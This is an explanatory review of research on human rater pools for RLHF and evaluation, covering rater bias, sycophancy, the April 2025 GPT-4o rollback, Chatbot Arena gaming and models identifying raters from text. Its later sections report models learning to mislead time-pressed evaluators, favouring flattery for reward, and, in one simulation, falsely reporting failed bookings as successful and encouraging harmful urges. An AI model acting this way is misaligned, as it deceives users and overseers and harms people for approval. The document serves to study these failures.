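A developer who can pay for a thousand judgements can have a thousand people judge one item each, or ten people judge the same hundred items. The best split depends on what the judgements are for. Most research on this concerns evaluation, where the aim is to reliably determine which of two models is better.

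In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to existing human ratings, including judgements of whether comments were toxic and whether chatbot conversations were safe. They then simulated two AI models, one that answered as the human raters did and another that answered the same way but with some noise added. For each budget and number of raters per item, they checked whether a standard significance test could distinguish the better model from the worse one.

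When models were scored only on how often they matched the majority answer, having many items and few raters usually worked best. On the toxicity data, this took 2,500 ratings, with one rater per item. When the full spread of answers was compared, 1,000 ratings were enough, but the best result came from 120 raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. The researchers did not check these results with new ratings because, they say, collecting them was beyond their budget.

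The simulation also treated every rating as independent, although in practice the same person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to each. If five people judge all the items, only adding more raters can cancel out their strictness, because the same five would judge any extra items just as strictly.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings while tracking who made each one. In the toxicity data, all 20 comments in a batch had the same raters. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to tell the two models apart rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures, including accuracy, and at least doubled on the others. Ignoring who made each rating can therefore make a difference between two models look more certain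 than it is.

For other purposes, it is better to collect a few judgements on each of many items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to test how well a few votes on an item predict the votes of a whole panel. In one collection, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 units and the second by 0.221. When the aim was to predict the panel's votes across many items, spreading a fixed number of labels evenly beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

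A developer could also assign extra raters only to items that people are likely to disagree on, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests. The paper's models predicted disagreement moderately well from the items alone. But they often underestimated it on items that split raters into opposing camps, so this method would miss some of the items that most need extra raters.

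None of these studies measured whether a model learned to flatter its raters. Their results show how to make a verdict repeatable, but a pool of raters with a strong shared bias can reliably repeat a wrong verdict. For training data, the statistical model favours collecting one rating for most comparisons, dividing the comparisons among many raters, and using a small overlapping set to measure disagreement. In the summarisation project, about 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared set.

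A developer with money for 20,000 comparisons could have one rater judge each of 18,000 pairs of responses and five raters judge each of another 400. If no rater judges more than 500 pairs in total, the effective number of raters will be at least 40. The developer should apply a similar cap within each subject.

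## Biases that raters share

Adding raters doesn't reduce the errors they share, so the choice of raters affects which errors remain. Shared errors can come from who the raters are, how the developer selects and instructs them, or the conditions they work in. The best-studied shared error is a preference for responses that agree with the rater.

### How much raters favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in the ratings that crowd workers had produced for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They took 15,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large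 reward model trained on the same data.

All else equal, no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

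That analysis didn't separate users who were wrong from users who were right, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did so for three datasets: the same Anthropic ratings, votes from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and Meta's Community Alignment. An AI grader labelled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The last column below leaves out pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable.

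| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable response won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In the first two datasets, the split is close to the six-to-four vote in the antibiotics example. In Community Alignment, it is close to even. Much of the preference for agreement was also harmless, because it appeared in cases where the user was right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn from such cases that agreement is good in general.

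The datasets differ most where agreement does harm. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3 points. Raters in all three datasets conversed with the models themselves, so author-coupled rating can't fully explain the differences. The raters, instructions and available responses also differed, and the comparison can't separate their effects. But it shows that the preference for agreement varies a lot between pools, so a developer should measure it in their own pool before training.

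A weak average preference can also hide serious failures when the false answer is well written. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They prompted a model to agree convincingly, generated 4,096 such replies to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

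Five human crowd workers rated each pair. They also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to a stranger's question and could not look anything up. The researchers asked for persuasive falsehoods and selected the best of thousands, so the results show how raters cope with skilled flattery, and everyday ratings probably go wrong less often.

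### From a tilt in the ratings to a sycophantic model

Shapira and colleagues prove when a preference for agreement makes the trained model more sycophantic. They begin with a fixed reward and a prompt that contains a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

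where *r* is the reward, β is how hard the developer pushes for it, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting policy's responses. The denominator is always positive. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated, under the starting policy, with the weight that training gives to high rewards.

In the antibiotics example, the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and the agreeing reply scores 0.41 more than the correcting one. With β = 1, the agreeing reply gets a weight of 1.5 and the correcting reply gets 1. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1), or 0.105, and the average weight is 1.15. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives an increase of nine percentage points, to 39%.

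The factor 0.3 × 0.7 matters because training can only reinforce replies that the policy already produces. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that is confident of the facts is effectively safe from this amplification, but this depends on how strongly the developer optimizes. If the starting policy agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise this to 1.5%, but β = 10 would raise it to 37%.

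Under gentle training, only the average scores matter, and agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger training, a few exceptional replies can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0, 90% of agreeing replies score −0.5, and the other 10% are so charming that they score 3. Agreeing replies then score lower on average than corrections, and training with β = 0.1 reduces their share from 30% to 29.8%. But β = 1 raises it to 52%, because stronger training gives much more weight to the charming replies. Best-of-*N* sampling follows a similar rule, but uses a response's rank among the policy's outputs instead of its exact score.

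The difference in scores comes from mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing reply with a correction, because only these comparisons can favour agreement over correction. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing reply in each mixed pair, then average them. If raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. If they don't, the same conclusion holds as long as the number is far enough from zero compared with the reward model's error.

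Averaging log-odds gives extra weight to lopsided votes. Suppose agreement with a false belief wins 55% of the votes in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% in the tenth, where the belief is plainly dangerous. The average log-odds are −0.28, so the reward favours correction even though agreement won most of the pairs. A developer could therefore offset raters' mild preference for agreement by including comparisons in which nearly all of them recognise the error.

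These theorems assume unlimited comparisons, so a shared tilt has the same effect in a pool of any size. A developer who can't remove the tilt could subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 would stop training from increasing agreement. Such agreement is hard to detect reliably, especially when a response only implies it.

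Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user over correcting them. They added a user's wrong suggestion, or a challenge to the model's first answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common, and on the others it made agreement rarer, as the theory predicts. Reward models add errors of their own, so the 30% to 40% figure doesn't show how often human raters would have preferred the agreeing responses.

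### Groups of raters

Raters with similar backgrounds can share errors unrelated to agreement. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen et al., 2021) studied Wikipedia comments, each labelled toxic or not by about ten people. Native English speakers called 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%, counting only comments that both groups had labelled. Women called 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%. Across three similar datasets, age, gender and first language made a significant difference in most of the tests, while education made no significant difference. Replacing a pool of native speakers with an even mix of native and non-native speakers would lower the share of comments labelled toxic from 16.9% to about 14.4%.

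Some evidence also suggests that such differences reach the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives gave ratings for emotional awareness that were 27% higher than those of liberals, and Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than those of White participants.

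The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between White and Black raters' models was 4.7 points. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than models trained on men's. This experiment comes unusually close to the ideal test for rater pools because it changed who did the rating and held the number of ratings fixed, but it did not measure sycophancy.

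A rater's group is still a poor guide to their individual judgment. Raters within each group agreed little about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. Ali and colleagues also found that how they combined ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using only the majority's verdict. Demographic quotas may also miss the differences between raters that matter for a given subject. For example, a pool could match the census on age, gender and ethnicity even if most of its members wrongly believed that antibiotics kill viruses.

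### Screening and instructions

Developers can create shared errors through the way they select raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider, provide independent evidence about the facts or public opinion, or, as representatives of the public, decide how the system should behave. Testing raters against the developers' own answers suits the first role, but if the developers want independent evidence, it may exclude the people who could have corrected them.

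Suppose a test has 20 questions and uses Safe RLHF's pass mark of 90%, but the researchers have the wrong answer to three of the questions. A candidate who answers all 20 correctly scores 85% and fails, while one who makes the same three mistakes as the researchers can score 100%. Using questions with answers from an outside source, such as published medical guidance, would avoid this problem.

Instructions affect the whole pool at once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If the examples in a rater's handbook all reward warmth, many raters will probably adopt the second meaning. They will then agree more with each other and give the same answers when asked again, so checking for agreement or consistency won't reveal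 the change. Coyne points out that wording can also change the task. Raters asked whether most people would find an output offensive have to predict other people's opinions, while raters asked about company policy have to apply the designers' rules.

Even careless ratings may not cancel out in a large pool. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters tended to err in the same direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, since the remaining raters may differ from those removed in other ways.

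### Strain at work

Tiring or distressing work could also lead raters to make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, as a hypothesis, that raters under lasting strain come to prefer replies that give immediate comfort and unconditional validation. It offers no direct evidence that this has affected any model. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate disturbing content, and much less concerns people who compare chatbot responses.

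The paper uses illustrative figures to show how this could matter. Suppose a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. If the pool would otherwise be evenly split, the comforting reply wins 53% of the time, and the reward gap is 0.12. With β = 10, even this small gap would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by about 3.3.

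Raters who work for the same supplier may also have similar schedules and see similar material, which would correlate their errors. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. By the same formula, 50 groups of 20 would provide about as much as 345. Spreading the work across more suppliers could help, though it wouldn't remove the bias if every supplier's workers were under the same strain. Nobody has measured this correlation among the people who compare responses for RLHF.

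The most direct of the hypothesis's five predictions is that raters' preference for validating replies should grow as they see more distressing material, but only companies with records of individual raters can test this. Outsiders could test some of the others. Models affected by the bias should offer prolonged comfort mainly in response to distress or loneliness, and models trained with different workforces should differ most on such prompts. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for changes in topic, model and instructions.

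### Experts and general raters

Experts should share fewer factual errors in their own field, but there are few public measurements of how much difference they make. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and that a group of AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. The 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree, because a rater who disagrees with an expert has not necessarily made a mistake. In OpenAI's summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

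Sharma and colleagues roughly estimate how far better judgement could reduce sycophancy. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the best reply to each. About 75% of the winning replies were sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model chose them, compared with about 25% when an imaginary perfect judge did. Real experts would probably fall in between.

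Experts also share biases. Twelve pharmacists might all prefer a thorough reply full of warnings, even though a patient with a cold would stop reading it halfway through. Coyne recommends dividing the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable process for each. Here, pharmacists could judge whether the reply is correct, and a mixed group of patients could judge whether it is clear.

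### When raters cannot check the answer

Expertise does little to help raters who have no time to apply it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people who have only a few minutes to judge them. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes for each answer, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. In the second task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

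For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, one with a reward model based on human judgements of similar answers and the other with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
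|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first case and 18.3 points in the last, while the models' actual accuracy barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Most evaluators did worse after the models were trained, which suggests that they shared a weakness. The two reading rewards were based on other people's ratings from earlier projects, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of these evaluators.

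The size of the effect is in doubt, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the original researchers had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward models did not receive the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

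Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they also ran the new model and prompts with the passage cut short and withheld from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original pattern.

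Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply that appears in the forum version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often cuts inputs short. They also point out that they never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so.

The critique does not refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retest the other reading reward or rerun the programming experiment. Higher accuracy also doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more or less convincing. Suppose evaluators still accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after the corrected training, up from 46.7% before it. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still fall from about 24% to 20%, because the model would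 be wrong less often.

The original experiment therefore shows that people accept more false answers from a model whose training rewarded plausibility but gave it little chance to be right. It does not reliably show how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model can gain approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common.

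Adding more raters would not have helped if they had the same three minutes and lacked the same passage. Raters need the source material and enough time to use it, and the reward model needs the source material too. If a comparison is still too hard to check, a developer can let raters flag it and then leave it out of the training data, so that the model isn't rewarded for an answer that only sounded right.

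## Ratings from users and public voters

Products and public websites can collect judgements from hundreds of thousands of people, with new raters joining every day. A pool that large dilutes individual quirks but not tastes that most raters share. The closest real cases are a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days and Chatbot Arena, the public voting site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena.

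### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Within two days the company realised the model was misbehaving, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

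In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account three days later. The update had combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

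An example with invented numbers shows how little this can take. Suppose the primary reward scores the correcting reply about antibiotics 0.3 higher than the agreeing one. If the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, training with β = 10 cuts agreement to 2%. If a second reward, based on users' ratings, scores the agreeing reply 0.41 higher, that reply leads by 0.11 in total, and the same training raises agreement to 56%. For given reward scores, the result doesn't depend on how many users supplied the ratings.

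OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model before any users see it, generally looked good, but none of its release checks specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

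The trial was a weak check because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had just rewarded the model for getting them. The expert testers knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which gave them a standard from outside the rater pool. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

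The incident shows that a huge user base doesn't prevent sycophancy, but not that a large rater pool causes it, because several things changed at once and OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained on fewer people's ratings. Neither account gives the number of people whose ratings went into training. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was, since the first account describes them as a regular part of training. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

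### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can keep talking to both unnamed models before they vote. The options are that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain, it then fits a Bradley-Terry model, as developers do when they train a reward model, but gives each chatbot a single score instead of scoring each response. On the published scale, the predicted chance that A beats B is

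$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A six-to-four split corresponds to a gap of 70 points, and scores at the top are closer together than that. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the ranking, put the leader at 1,527 points in late November 2026 and the model in 29th place at 1,482. By the formula, the leader would win only 56% of decisive votes against that model. A lot of money now depends on such differences. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

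The pool is very large, even after allowing for how unevenly the votes are spread among voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The site derives each identifier from a network address, so several people may share one, and one person may have several. The busiest 1% cast 22% of the votes in the main analysis. The formula that gave an upper limit of 18 equally active raters for WebGPT gives an upper limit of more than 70,000 here. If one voter from the busiest 1% always chose the response with a proverb, and proverbs made no difference to anyone else, such responses would win about 50.003% of the time.

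Tastes that voters share have far larger effects. In a 2025 analysis, Arena had an AI model label the tone of chatbots' answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point rating gap, more than twice the gap between first and 29th place. The analysis is observational, and the very positive answers may also have been better. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them.

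Voters also share a tendency to miss errors. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 randomly selected comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In one match-up, voters preferred the stronger model 81% of the time, compared with 87% and 89% for the two experts, so the weaker model did better with the public than with experts who checked the facts.

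### Private variants and the Llama 4 case

Developers can also use the site to find out what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that companies were testing unreleased variants of their models under disguised names and could choose which one to publish. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 such variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when they included variants on the site's leaderboard for images.

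Part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring variant is luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena points out in its reply that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. A company that can keep the higher score still benefits from that noise. If 27 identical variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

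The size of this gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice determines the result. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new visitors vote. It also says that any company may test variants, and that if a company tests more than ten at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Even 11 points could have lifted the model ranked seventh in November 2026 just past the one ranked third, although the site treats scores within the margin of error as tied.

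New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from a style voters actually like. For the launch of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta submitted a special version that took second place. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that this version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The standard version later ranked 32nd, though neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally. Meta's announcement had called the special version an "experimental chat version", but the site's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted by Simon Willison, 2025).

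The organisers responded to Singh's paper by saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", according to The Decoder. This is true only when voters choose an answer because it is better, not because of its emoticons.

Companies can also train on the data they collect. A developer that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To measure how training on this data affects performance, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

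| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge declined slightly, so the gain was specific to arena-style prompts. An AI judge decided who won, so the result isn't direct evidence that the model had learned to sway voters, and Arena objects that the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's own, but that figure may not hold for a model trained on arena data. Some of the improvement could also come from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

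### Correcting the scores for style

The organisers' main remedy is a statistical correction called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in 2024. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the equation that predicts votes. With length as the only style feature, the equation is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

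where θ is a model's corrected strength and γ is the value voters place on length. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives *z* = 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. (The site also rescales *z* before fitting.) If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ absorbs that advantage and the long-winded model's θ falls.

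The site applied the same method to headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The special version of Llama 4 Maverick fell from second place to fifth. In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, and Maverick and Grok-3 dropped while Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes the company's rival leaderboard, which also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

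Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction penalises real quality. The method corrects only for features that someone has measured, and agreement with the user is not among them. A reply that endorses the antibiotics plan would get no adjustment if it matched the reply correcting the plan in length, formatting and tone. Style control also does not change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still reward the style.

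### Voters who choose themselves

Voters on a public site volunteer rather than being recruited. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A model that pleases these voters may not please other users, such as patients or pharmacists.

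Users of a product also choose when to rate. Suppose 1,000 people with colds receive the correction about antibiotics. It helps 700, of whom 1% press thumbs-up, and annoys the other 300, of whom 4% press thumbs-down. The developer sees 7 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down for a reply that helped most people.

Individual voters may also differ a lot from the average. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active voters. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 under one scoring method and 0.04 under the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking serves most individuals badly. But each voter had put an average of only 59 different questions to about 20 models, and the two methods gave very different answers from the same votes, so much of the disagreement is probably noise.

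Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues tracked pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even after they controlled for prompts and website changes. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share stayed flat throughout 2024.

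Comparisons are therefore a steadier basis for training than thumbs ratings, because a thumbs-down from 2024 may reflect a higher standard than one from 2023. Developers can correct for this drift by having users keep rating some responses from an old, unchanged model. Chen and colleagues used other models' votes in this way, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. The steadiness of the comparisons doesn't show whether flattery swayed voters, though, because the "stronger" model in each pair was the one they preferred overall.

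## What a model can tell about its rater

A chatbot can learn about a user who rates its answers from the messages that user has sent, sometimes hundreds of them. It has no information about a hired rater when it responds, because that rater only compares two finished answers to a stranger's question. Williams and colleagues conclude that a model can exploit such raters only through behaviour that works on average across all of them. The main exception they mention is raters who converse with the model, as the workers who helped train Anthropic's 2022 assistant did.

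A model can receive information about a rater in several ways. A product may insert a profile before the user's message, such as a paragraph with the rater's age, job and interests. It may also insert notes or excerpts from earlier chats, a feature usually called memory. People also mention facts about themselves when they ask for help, and their way of writing can reveal things they didn't mean to share, such as where they grew up. A developer can switch off profiles and memory while collecting ratings, but if raters write the prompts, their messages can still reveal information about them.

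Software can also reveal a rater's identity to the model by accident. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked models to name the author of a text. In an early run, the programming tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed a text that person had written. A developer should therefore check everything the rating software sends to the model, including details that no rater typed.

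### Guessing attributes and names from text

By 2023, models could infer a lot about people from ordinary posts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled each user by hand for up to eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. In one of their examples, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. The researchers scored only labels they were fairly sure of, so the figure applies to attributes that a careful human could also work out.

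A model can also draw information out of people in conversation. In simulated chats, Staab and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chatbot hidden instructions to find out each user's age, sex and location. It guessed correctly 59% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

Newer models can often name the writer of a text. Desai and colleagues gave each model a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

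A model's ability to identify a rater from their writing depends on how much of that person's writing it saw in training. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it had rated as completely unfamiliar. Many hired raters have probably published little, so a model is unlikely to name them.

A model can exploit a rater's taste without knowing the rater's name. It only has to distinguish the rater from the rest of the pool, which is easier when the pool is small. A yes-or-no fact that splits a pool in half supplies one bit of information, and singling out one of *n* equally active raters takes log₂ *n* bits. That is 3.6 bits for 12 raters, 5.3 for 40 and about 21 for two million. Four well-chosen facts, such as whether the writer uses British spelling, could be enough to tell 12 pharmacists apart.

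If the raters in a small pool write their own prompts, training on their ratings might also make a model familiar with raters who have published nothing. No published study appears to have measured whether this happens.

### A model that targeted 2% of its users

A model's ability to recognise a person is harmless until something rewards the model for using it. Williams and colleagues simulated how this could happen. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. In each round, the model replied to new opening messages, while another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model, using the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

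| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
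| Political questions | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

When every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful.
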